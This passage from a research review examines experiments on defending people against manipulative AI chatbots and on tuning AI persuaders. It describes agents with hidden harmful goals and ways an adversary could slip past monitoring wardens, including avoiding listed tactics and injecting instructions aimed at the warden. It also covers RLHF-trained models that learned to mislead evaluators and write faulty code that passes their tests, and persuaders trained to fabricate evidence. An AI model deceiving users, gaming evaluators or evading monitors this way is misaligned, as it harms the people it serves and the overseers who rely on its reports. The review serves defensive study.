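|---|---|---|---|
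| McGuire and Papageorgis | Refutations | Researchers, using the refuted arguments | Fixed message |
| McGuire | Refutations, supporting arguments or both | Researcher, in two versions per belief | Fixed message; new arguments match what a defense-informed persuader might choose |
| Fransen and colleagues | Refutations | 1961 text on antibiotics, new text on education | Fixed message |
| Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues | Warning, or reply to a petition | Existing petition | Fixed message, chosen for its effect on the public |
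| Cook and colleagues | Lesson on fake experts | The same petition | Fixed message |
| Chun and colleagues | Lesson on fake experts | Researchers, adapting real texts, with some help from ChatGPT | Fixed message |
| Basol and colleagues | *Bad News* | 18 fake headlines | Fixed message |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues | *Bad News* | Mostly real posts and headlines | Fixed message, with and without taught techniques |
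| YouTube videos | Lessons on techniques | Researchers | Fixed message |
| Spampatti and colleagues | Six inoculations | Real climate disinformation | Fixed messages in a series |
| Ho and colleagues | Phishing training | Prepared phishing simulations | Fixed messages of varying strength |
| Pennycook and Rand | Accuracy prompts | Real headlines from fact-checkers | Fixed message |
| Danry and colleagues, 2023 | Explanations phrased as questions | Prepared flawed statements | Fixed message; the AI asking questions was honest |
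| Danry and colleagues, 2025 | None; compared types of explanation and reader | Language model | Fixed message |
| Tao and colleagues | Written reasons | GPT-4.1, following the researchers' list of flaws | Closest to a fixed message; fitted to the student's draft but not to the defense |
| Friedman and colleagues | Different response lengths | GPT-5, with errors added by the researchers | Fixed message |

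## Do tests with live AI persuaders count as adaptive tests?

In four experiments from 2026, people with a defense talked to an AI meant to influence them. A test is adaptive only if someone designs or tunes the attack with the defense in mind, and none of the four met this standard. In these experiments, meeting it depends on whether the AI had information about the defense, whether people's use of the defense was visible to it, and whether anyone revised the AI after it failed. An AI that can answer objections still seems much closer to an adaptive attacker than a headline or a petition does.

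### Four defenses and their results

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests DISARM, an interface that labels manipulation during a conversation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they found eight statements, such as that overworking can lead to better outcomes. Each then discussed one of these topics with an AI agent for seven to ten messages. The agent posed as an ordinary adviser but had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

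After the chatbot's third reply, participants with DISARM saw a notice that it could be manipulative. Tags under its replies showed the kind of pressure it was using, and participants could click to see the specific tactic and the aim it might serve. Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a second AI as an adviser. This "warden" read the conversation and sent the participant a private note when it suspected manipulation, but it couldn't block or change the other AI's messages. The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant use, which plan to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting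 the weaker candidate hired. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when it detects a "dark pattern", meaning a behavior that steers people against their own interests. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used five such patterns: flattering them, favoring one brand, claiming to have had human experiences, slipping in topics they hadn't asked about and giving harmful advice.

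| Defense | Steered suggestions followed | Compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | |
| Warning during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% | $p = .004$ |
| Warning during the chat, which people had to answer in writing | 63.0% | $p = .147$ |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | $p = .073$ |
| Briefing beforehand, with a writing exercise | 59.3% | $p = .073$ |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect. But each group had 30 people, and both briefings lowered compliance by about 12 percentage points. The experiment is too small to show that briefing people in advance doesn't work, or that it works less well than a warning.

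The fourth defense is a lesson about AI in general. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and pick the answers that a reward system scores highest. Some of the exercises show how a model learns to write persuasive or manipulative text. A control group watched a video on the history of AI instead. Each of the 274 participants then faced one of three persuaders, which asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money for no stated purpose or promoted particular hotels.

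The persuaders succeeded with 59.4% of the control group and 48.2% of those who had taken the tutorial, a drop of about a fifth. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% ($p = .045$). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they fell by more than the success rate did. The evidence is fairly weak. The reduction in odds could plausibly be from 4% to 65%, a simple comparison of the two success rates gives a $p$ of about .06, and the effect was not significant for any of the three persuaders separately.

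### What the persuaders were told

Fan and colleagues print their persuaders' instructions. The persuader that tried to extract money was told that the person had $100, how many rounds of conversation it would have, and some of the person's demographic details. It was also told to do anything in its power to get the money. Fan and colleagues adapted these instructions, with minor changes, from MakeMePay, an existing OpenAI test of manipulation between AI models. The instructions did not mention the tutorial.

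The hotel agent had the most elaborate way of adjusting to a participant. After the first round, it reviewed the conversation before each recommendation and decided whether to promote a different hotel, with a limit of three. It was also instructed to vary its strategies and avoid repeating itself. It could change course when a recommendation failed, but only in response to what that person wanted. It began the next conversation with the same instructions and no record of what had worked on other people who had taken the tutorial.

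The general instructions in Wachowiak and colleagues' paper told the adversary to be natural and brief and to persuade the other party, but didn't mention a warden. The warden's notes went only to the participant, so the adversary could learn about them only from the participant's replies.

In half of the manipulative conversations, the adversary also received the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. With this profile, its success rate ranged from 19 percentage points lower to 20 points higher, depending on the decision, and none of the differences was significant. Even a useful profile would not have made the test adaptive, because an adversary that knows someone is agreeable still doesn't know that another AI will object if it appeals to guilt.

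The DISARM paper doesn't print its agent's full prompt, but none of the rules it describes concerns the disclosures. The agent did get occasional hints about them, because participants with DISARM challenged the agent's motives in 4.6% of their messages, for example by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them. As with the hotel agent, nothing it learned this way carried over to the next participant.

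AI Watchdog's chatbot had the least freedom. The researchers fixed in advance the turns at which it would manipulate and the pattern it would use at each. In the trip-planning task, it paid a compliment at turn 3, favored a hotel at turn 6, claimed a personal memory or physical sensation at turn 9, introduced an unrequested topic at turn 12 and encouraged high-calorie indulgence at turn 15. Its instructions were to be helpful on all other turns. GPT-4o wrote the messages, so the wording suited each conversation, but the chatbot couldn't press a point or drop a tactic that wasn't working. It was closer to a fixed message than to a conversational persuader, and resembled the flawed suggestions that Tao and colleagues fitted to each student's draft.

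Some researchers did choose persuaders likely to be effective. The DISARM experiment used the eight statements on which an earlier version of the agent had changed people's beliefs most. It also used only harmful aims, which had produced the largest changes in that earlier study. Wachowiak and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash as the adversary because Gemini models had been good at pursuing hidden goals in simulations. Such choices make a test more demanding, as the choice of a widely believed climate petition did in 2017, but they don't tailor the attack to the defense.

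The DISARM researchers also revised their agent after watching people use it alongside an early version of the interface. In 12 interviews, participants often found the manipulation so obvious that they saw little reason to open the explanations, so the researchers made the agent subtler. They wanted people to learn something from the disclosures that they hadn't already noticed, whereas an attacker would have kept whichever changes helped the agent get past the disclosures. The revision probably made manipulation harder to spot without DISARM, but it couldn't hide anything from DISARM, because the labels came from the agent's own plan. It therefore likely made the interface look more useful.

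### How the persuaders' rules affected the results

Before each reply, the DISARM agent chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface showed this choice to the participant. The researchers call this an oracle design. It lets them test whether disclosures help people without first building software to detect manipulation. This is a sensible way to begin, but the result applies to a manipulator that reports its own tactics truthfully.

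Labels from an independent detector would have been much worse. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by hand, and a language model labeled the same replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, and between 0.01 and 0.11 when the model was compared with them. Even the researchers often disagreed about which tactic a reply used, so a better model might not solve the problem. DISARM would probably have protected people less if its labels had often been wrong. An agent with information about where the labels came from could also have written an innocent plan and then a manipulative reply.

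The agent also had to abandon any tactic or aim after three uses, and it could not pursue the same aim twice in a row. The researchers set these limits to make it unpredictable, but the limits also stopped it from sticking with whatever worked best on a particular person, which is what an attacker trying to maximize success would do. Since they applied with and without DISARM, they don't necessarily bias the comparison. They do make 3.3 points a poor guide to how far a less restricted agent could move people who have the disclosures.

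The instruction to back off when a participant resisted is a bigger problem, because it may have affected the two groups differently. If the disclosures led people to push back more often, the agent also backed off more often with them, whereas a determined manipulator would have answered the objection or tried something else. Part of the 12-point difference between the groups would then come from the agent backing off. The researchers classified participants' replies only in the DISARM group, so their analysis doesn't show how much more that group resisted.

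A manipulator that knew about the delay before the first notice could also exploit it by putting its best arguments into the first three replies. DISARM tags those replies afterwards, which might undo some of the damage, but people would already have read them without a warning.

In the AI Watchdog experiment, the attack suited the detector unusually well. For one of the five patterns, the researchers told the chatbot to describe its favored option in two or three warm sentences and the alternative in exactly one plain sentence. They told the detector to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other. The instructions for the other four patterns matched similarly. This is the reverse of an adaptive test, in which the attacker gets a description of the defense. The researchers also picked the detector from nine candidates for its agreement with the script, which was 92%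 during selection and about 80% in the experiment. A chatbot that gave each hotel two sentences but omitted the favored one's lower rating might have escaped detection.

The warden is more like a defense people could use, since it was a less capable model than the adversary and had to judge an open conversation without seeing the adversary's plans. But its instructions list tactics to look for, including false urgency, impersonation of an authority, guilt and growing pressure after someone resists. An adversary that had read the list could avoid them all.

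The hiring decision suggests how that might work. The warden lowered the adversary's success by 38 to 45 points in the other decisions but by only 19 points in this one, a drop that was not statistically significant. An AI can favor the weaker candidate by discussing each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, as an honest consultant would. The warden also often mistook honest discussion of this kind for steering. The wording filter in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* had the same difficulty.

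The warden is also a language model that reads text written by an adversary, so it may be vulnerable to prompt injection. An adversary that knew about the warden could include instructions for it, or tell the participant in advance that automated safety advice tends to be overcautious. Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test either approach.

### Recognizing manipulation and resisting it

Earlier inoculation studies often measured whether people could recognize a manipulative technique. The live experiments also measured what people believed or chose, and those results often conflicted with the recognition results.

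Participants in AI Watchdog could flag any message that seemed manipulative. Four in five never flagged a manipulative message. People who received dismissable warnings flagged 4.3% of these messages, about the same as the 3.7% flagged by people with no defense. Nor did they report afterwards that they had noticed more manipulation. But they followed fewer of the chatbot's suggestions. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people with no defense picked it, compared with 13% of those who received dismissable warnings.

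People may have noticed more than they flagged. Flagging took an extra click, and people who received warnings had little reason to report a pattern the dog had already named. Still, the same mismatch appeared when the researchers compared the five patterns. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience most often, at 14%, but followed the accompanying suggestions 73.3% of the time. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed the suggestions that came with it most often, at 77%. They were least likely to follow biased descriptions of two named options, perhaps because they could compare the options for themselves.

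DISARM lowered participants' trust in the agent's good intentions (from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale) more than their willingness to act on its advice (from 4.24 to 3.23). Challenging the agent's motives more often was not reliably associated with moving less toward its goal. Participants who argued with what it said moved slightly less, and those who mostly went along with it moved more ($r = .28$). These are only correlations, and people who are hard to persuade may simply argue more.

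LLMimic's participants scored higher on AI literacy than the control group, but this did not explain their resistance to persuasion. They were no more confident that they could tell when AI was influencing them. They rated the hotel agent as more persuasive than the control group did (5.23 versus 4.44 on a seven-point scale), although fewer of them chose a hotel it promoted.

So a test that measures only recognition can miss a defense that works, as it would have with AI Watchdog's dismissable warnings. It can also make a defense look effective when people spot the manipulation but follow the advice anyway.

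### Effects on honest advice

Only Wachowiak and colleagues included a full benign condition. When the AI was honest, a warden lowered the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 points. That drop is about a quarter the size of the 35-point reduction in manipulation. The harm was clearest in hiring and investment. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated honest advice to choose the fund with the best expected return as a sign of manipulation.

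In the other two decisions, the warden did less harm, or none, to people dealing with an honest AI. People with a warden were less willing to give an honest coding assistant access to a folder, but they usually offered to upload the file it needed. In the board decision, the warden led more people to the better plan even when the AI was honest. The 8.6-point average is therefore a rough guide at best, since a different set of decisions could have produced a much larger or smaller one.

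Fan and colleagues' charity agent partly substitutes for a benign condition because it was raising money for a real cause. The tutorial reduced the share of people who donated to the charity from 75.9% to 69.2%, and the share who gave money to the manipulative agent from 32.4% to 26.2%. Neither change was significant, but their similar size suggests a general resistance to persuasion. However, participants who gave money gave more to the charity after the tutorial and less to the manipulative agent. Neither case involved real money.

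Every agent in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so we don't know how people would have responded to an honest one under the same notice. By the end of the study, confidence that AI assistants in general care about their users' interests had also fallen more among DISARM's users than in the control group. AI Watchdog's participants made some choices after ordinary, helpful messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether the warnings affected those choices. This would be useful to know because the detector raised about four alarms per person at turns where the script called for no manipulation.

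### What a live conversation adds

The researchers have good reasons for testing defenses in conversation. The DISARM paper points out that an agent, unlike a social media post, can change its arguments when a person reveals something new. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that manipulative replies come mixed with useful ones, so people don't know in advance which to examine. People also have to keep working on a task while they decide whether to trust the AI. Someone who judges a list of headlines well may do worse under these conditions.

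AI Watchdog offers some evidence that results from simpler tests don't always hold in longer conversations. In earlier studies of single decisions, requiring people to respond before they continued reduced their overreliance on AI. In a conversation of more than a dozen turns, requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit over a warning that people could dismiss. The groups were too small to establish whether the required reply works better in long conversations, a question that a single-message test could not have addressed.

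Live persuaders also have larger effects, which makes it easier to tell whether a defense reduces them. Chun and colleagues couldn't tell whether their lesson had helped, partly because the misleading articles changed beliefs so little. By contrast, the DISARM agent moved beliefs by 15 points out of 100, and the warden's adversary succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time.

However, conversation does not provide the search that an adaptive test needs. In the earlier notation, a persuader with one set of instructions is a single attack $a$, even if it writes something different to each person. The DISARM experiment therefore measured $s(a)$ for one attack, on 238 people who had the defense. Fan and colleagues measured it for three attacks, and Wachowiak and colleagues for four.

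A real operator could read the failed conversations, rewrite the instructions and try again. It could also use a stronger model than those in the four experiments, which were all small, fast or already old by late 2026. Models trained to succeed at persuasion would be stronger still, even without knowledge of the defense.

These results may still be a fair guide to how well a defense works while few people use it. A company that builds a manipulative sales chatbot for millions of customers has little reason to redesign it to get past a warden that few of them use. That would change if a popular browser or phone included one.

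| Experiment | Could the persuader know about the defense? | How the persuader could adjust | Success without and with the defense | Test with honest advice | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Not from its published rules; occasional hints in replies | Changed tactics within a conversation; backed off when resisted | Beliefs moved 15.3 and 3.3 points | None | Conversational persuader |
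| Wachowiak and colleagues | Not from its published general instructions; warden's notes were private | Responded to the person; sometimes had a personal profile | 65.4% and 30.4% | Yes; right decisions fell by 8.6 points | Conversational persuader |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | No | Wording only; timing and type of manipulation were fixed | 71.7% and 53.7% (dismissable warning) | No separate results | Close to a fixed message |
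| Fan and colleagues | No | Responded to the person; hotel agent could switch hotels | 59.4% and 48.2% | Partial; charity donors fell from 75.9% to 69.2% | Conversational persuader |

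## How much does optimization add to deceptive persuasion?

A defense that works against an untuned persuader may later face one that an operator has tuned to succeed more often, so it matters how much tuning adds to deceptive persuasion.

Nearly all the research on such tuning uses people or models that have no particular defense, so it produces generally optimized persuaders. Let $s(a)$ be the success rate of persuader $a$ on people who have the defense, as before, and $u(a)$ its success rate on people who don't. The research looks for the persuader $a^*$ that maximizes $u$, and

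$$s(a^*) \le \max_{a \in A_B} s(a)$$

because an attacker who searches the same set of persuaders for success on defended people can do at least as well. The two searches may find different persuaders. Suppose a stream of statistics works best on untrained people, and a course teaches people to distrust statistics. Tuning on untrained people then makes the persuader rely on the very thing the course covers. The experiments below therefore show how much stronger an opponent can become, but they can't show that a given defense fails.

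### Tuning on people

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10.5 points, much more than the 6.9 points from a 200-word message by the same model.

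The researchers then varied the instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. When it was told to supply facts and evidence, the average shift was 10.6 points, 27% more. Some strategies from psychology did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values.

They also trained a separate reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The table compares the gains, with baselines from Hackenburg and colleagues' final manuscript, published in *Science*.

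| Change to the persuader | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks replies, open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |

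The reward model helped a small Llama model most, raising its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone with modest resources could build a persuader as good as a leading company's model of that time. But training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added a statistically insignificant 0.3 points.

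Personalization added very little. The researchers gave the persuader the listener's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations labeled with demographic and political details, and let the reward model use all this information. No method added more than 1 point in any study. The personality profiles in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment had no detectable benefit either. These results concern opinions on policy and a few one-off decisions, so they don't rule out a larger effect for a persuader that knows someone's private fears or debts.

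To estimate the combined effect of all the factors they studied, Hackenburg and colleagues identified the most persuasive combinations in part of the data and measured their effect in the rest, to guard against luck. The best combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at first, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2. The best persuader in a large search was therefore about 70% more effective than the average one on undefended people. A defense tested only on the average persuader could look much stronger than it is.

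That is far smaller than the jump from near zero to over 90% in attacks on language model defenses, but those attackers tuned their attacks on the defended models. The search on people was also less thorough. The researchers trained the reward model on past conversations and did not keep retraining it on its own successes and failures. It could also choose only among replies written under the same instructions, so they consider its gain a likely lower bound.

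*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives a reason to doubt one part of this result. It tested the same information prompt on four newer models in an experiment with 12,988 Americans and found no overall benefit. On immigration, the prompt raised support for the policy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for a plain instruction to persuade. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.9 and 13.3 points. With GPT-4.1, the information prompt was clearly worse than the plain instruction, raising support by 12.7 points compared with 17.1. A technique that a search finds on one model may not help another, so an operator who changes models may have to search again.

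### More claims, and more false ones

The persuaders in these political experiments argued for opinions, and most had no instructions to lie, but tuning still made them less accurate. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. The most persuasive combinations averaged 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average condition had about 6, 16% of them inaccurate.

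The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive. When they told one Llama model to use fabricated information, its persuasiveness fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. But this was a weak test of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

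*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, suggests that false claims work about as well as true ones, since both had similar associations with changes in opinion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false ($r = .05$). Tuning a model for persuasion therefore does little to discourage falsehoods. These results also matter for critical-thinking prompts, because a reader who stops to examine a claim must still be able to tell that it is wrong, and has little time to do so when a conversation contains dozens of claims.

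### AI persuaders and expert humans

The same follow-up compared AI with human persuaders who had strong reasons to succeed, in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. The AI persuaders used the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 study, so they had already benefited from prompt testing on tens of thousands of other people.

A four-round tournament also searched for the most persuasive humans. The 1,154 entrants competed to change strangers' opinions, and roughly the top tenth went on to the main experiment. These winners moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen people, though their practice and better pay may explain some of the gain. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, prepared arguments on issues they had chosen themselves and moved opinion by 8.3 points, still 4.6 points less than the AI.

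Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could see which of their earlier conversations had worked, practice against the AI, and look up what it would have written at any point in their own transcripts. Much like tuning a model, this linked past attempts to their results. The debaters learned to write longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5, and they stayed 4.1 points behind the AI.

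The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to about the debaters' length and speed (0.0 points, with a range of 1.7 either way). Without the restriction, it wrote about 294 words per reply, in under a second. The restriction also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because length, speed and the number of claims changed together, we can't tell which mattered most. An interface that keeps AI replies short and slow might still work as a defense, and unlike a lesson, it wouldn't depend on people spotting tricks. But an attacker who knew about the limit would look for whatever works best in 50 words, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not run that search.

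Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among people who answered again had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A persuader tuned for what people say right after a conversation may not be the best at changing their minds permanently. But the immediate effect may be enough for a scam or a vote the next day.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) provides the best comparison with humans for deception in the strict sense. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A chat partner tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding.

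| Partner | Chose the right answer when steered toward it | Chose the wrong answer when steered toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

The 45.7% figure includes people who would have chosen the wrong answer without any help, so it overstates the share whom Claude deceived. The 10-point difference from human partners is better evidence of Claude's skill. Everyone also knew that the advice might not be helpful, which amounts to a mild warning. Claude's influence weakened during the quiz, but human partners' influence did not, and Liu and colleagues think people discovered that Claude was unreliable. The model dates from 2024 and nobody had tuned it for deception, so the result is a starting point for estimating what a model tuned for deception could do.

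Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude won because it expressed more conviction than people did. The debater study found little support for this idea. Its AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words than humans, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI's advantage.

### Training on human approval

None of the studies so far repeatedly updated a persuader according to whether it fooled people. One experiment came closer, though its purpose was to study an ordinary training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the original model to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this makes a model more often right or only more convincing.

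They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly. After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, depending on the task and the reward model, but the work was hardly any more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on the preferences of chatbot users. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

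The question-answering model had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false conclusion. The other model's programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Neither model had been asked to do this. The evaluators' short deadlines probably made it easier, and both models were tiny by current standards, so the exact increases are weak evidence about present systems.

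The programming task also comes closest here to tuning against a defense. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed all the tests its evaluators devised. Checking a program with a few tests is a human defense in the broad sense, though the evaluators did it out of habit and had not been taught it as a way to resist deception. The reward, used as a proxy for the evaluators, correlated with their judgments (.59) almost as strongly as those judgments correlated with each other (.63), which may explain why training on it also worked against real people.

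### Tuning on simulated listeners

Training a persuader directly on people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually replace the listener with another language model. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, describe the basic training loop:

1. The sender, the model in training, receives a claim or a case and writes a message.
2. The receiver, a second model that never changes, reads the message and reports its new belief or decision.
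3. A program computes a reward from how far the receiver moved in the direction the sender wanted.
4. An algorithm adjusts the sender so that messages like the successful ones become more likely, and the loop starts again.

One common algorithm for the last step compares several conversations about the same case. If conversation $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

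where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The update makes the sender's words more likely where the advantage is positive and less likely where it is negative. Suppose a receiver starts with a belief of 0.1, and four conversations move it to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the advantages are about −1.1, −0.7, 0.2 and 1.5. If the fourth conversation succeeded because the sender invented a witness, the update makes inventing witnesses more likely. The reward depends only on the change in belief, so an honest success and a dishonest one count the same.

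*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The sender played the prosecutor and was supposed to use only the listed evidence, and the receiver played a juror. The fixed list made fabrications fairly easy to count, although another language model did the counting.

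When a juror started with a 10% belief in conviction, the untrained 4-billion-parameter sender raised that belief by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 86 points, close to the maximum possible of 90. Training took an 8-billion-parameter sender's average increase from 37 points to 86. Fabricated claims also rose with training, from about one per trial to more than six, and the senders misrepresented real evidence more often and put more direct pressure on the juror. These behaviors also appeared in tasks outside the training, such as persuading someone to view a house.

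Training against a more skeptical juror led to more dishonest arguments. By the end of training, 73% of arguments contained false information when the juror began undecided, compared with nearly all when the juror's initial belief was 10%. If people respond similarly, a defense that makes them harder to convince could push a tuned persuader toward more dishonest tactics. But the skeptical juror only started with a lower belief and had not learned to detect deception.

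The senders' fabrications became easier to recognize over the course of training, at least for a model that had the list of evidence. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, by contrast, had a harder time spotting errors after training. A sender has no reason to hide its fabrications if the receiver seldom penalizes them, so the kind of deception that training produces depends on what the receiver checks.

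Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, and Wei and colleagues tried to steer training toward them. Instructions describing which strategies were acceptable helped at first, but the effect wore off as training continued. Subtracting a penalty for each dishonest strategy cut their use by more than half, while the change in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter. A company that wants an honest sales assistant might accept this smaller gain in persuasion, but a deceptive operator would leave the penalty out.

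A more elaborate simulation also produced large gains. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, gave their simulated listeners hidden personalities and rules of resistance. A listener might push back against pressure, or become permanently immune to a strategy that the persuader had repeated more than twice without progress, a rule inspired by McGuire's work on inoculation. After each turn, the researchers read from the listener's internal probabilities how it would answer three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. If $B_t$ is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no" after turn $t$, the reward for the turn was

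$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

The persuader also earned a reward for the final decision. It won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% after training on final outcomes alone and 25.8% for the best model without this training. Rejections were about equally common for every persuader, so the training mostly won over listeners who would otherwise have stayed undecided. The training went through 1,800 scenarios twice, with four attempts at each scenario every time, for a total of about 14,400 conversations. An operator of a popular chatbot could collect that many conversations with real people, but could not read their beliefs after every sentence.

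It is uncertain how much of this skill would work on people. Cheng and You found that a trained sender's gains carried over to receivers built on other models, so the gains were not specific to one receiver. They also asked 45 people to review how the simulated receiver updated its beliefs, and the reviewers mostly found the updates reasonable. But the reviewers were judging transcripts, and the persuader never tried to change their minds. Cheng and You also cite an earlier study in which models' ratings of persuasiveness did not match human ratings well. Fabrication swayed the simulated jurors, but the one direct attempt to make a model lie more to real people brought no measurable gain.

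## Has anyone attacked a human defense while knowing how it works?

A few researchers have, mostly in experiments on questioning formats. In the most thorough case, people who knew every rule of a debate argued for wrong answers and kept finding ways to win. Another experiment used a message written to weaken inoculation. Two other studies come close. In one, an AI's replies became more persuasive when people checked its work, and in the other, researchers trained an adversary on a model of human choices. None of these studies involved revising a deceptive message until it worked on people who had taken an inoculation lesson or followed a critical-thinking prompt.

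### A warning against inoculation

*Inoculation Theory* (Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 312 participants that Banas and Miller published in 2013. In the full sequence, people read a message about inoculation, then read an inoculation, then watched a 40-minute clip from a film promoting conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. The fact-based inoculation disputed the film's claims with evidence, and the logic-based one pointed out faulty reasoning. A single page of text made the film less persuasive.

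Banas and Miller called the opening message metainoculation. It explained how inoculation works and asked people to consider both sides and think for themselves, without replying to anything in the inoculation. People who had read it got less protection from the inoculation that followed. Kitsch and colleagues don't give the size of the loss, so their account shows that such an attack can work but not how much protection remains.

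Banas and Miller's attack was defense-informed because they knew what defense they were attacking, but they did not tune the message by trial and error. People also received the message before they had the defense, whereas most attackers have to get past a defense that is already in place. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from.

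Because a metainoculation message doesn't depend on what the lesson says, one text might weaken many courses. The attacker has to reach people before the course does, which would be hard for the maker of a propaganda film but easy for the owner of a chatbot that people use every day. Such a message would also be hard to forbid, since a good critical-thinking course might give the same advice. Banas and Miller saw honest uses for it too. A doctor might use it on patients whom a disreputable source is trying to inoculate against medical advice.

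### Dishonest debaters

Debate is a questioning format that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the idea with people in all three roles. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one and could use any trick the rules allowed. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

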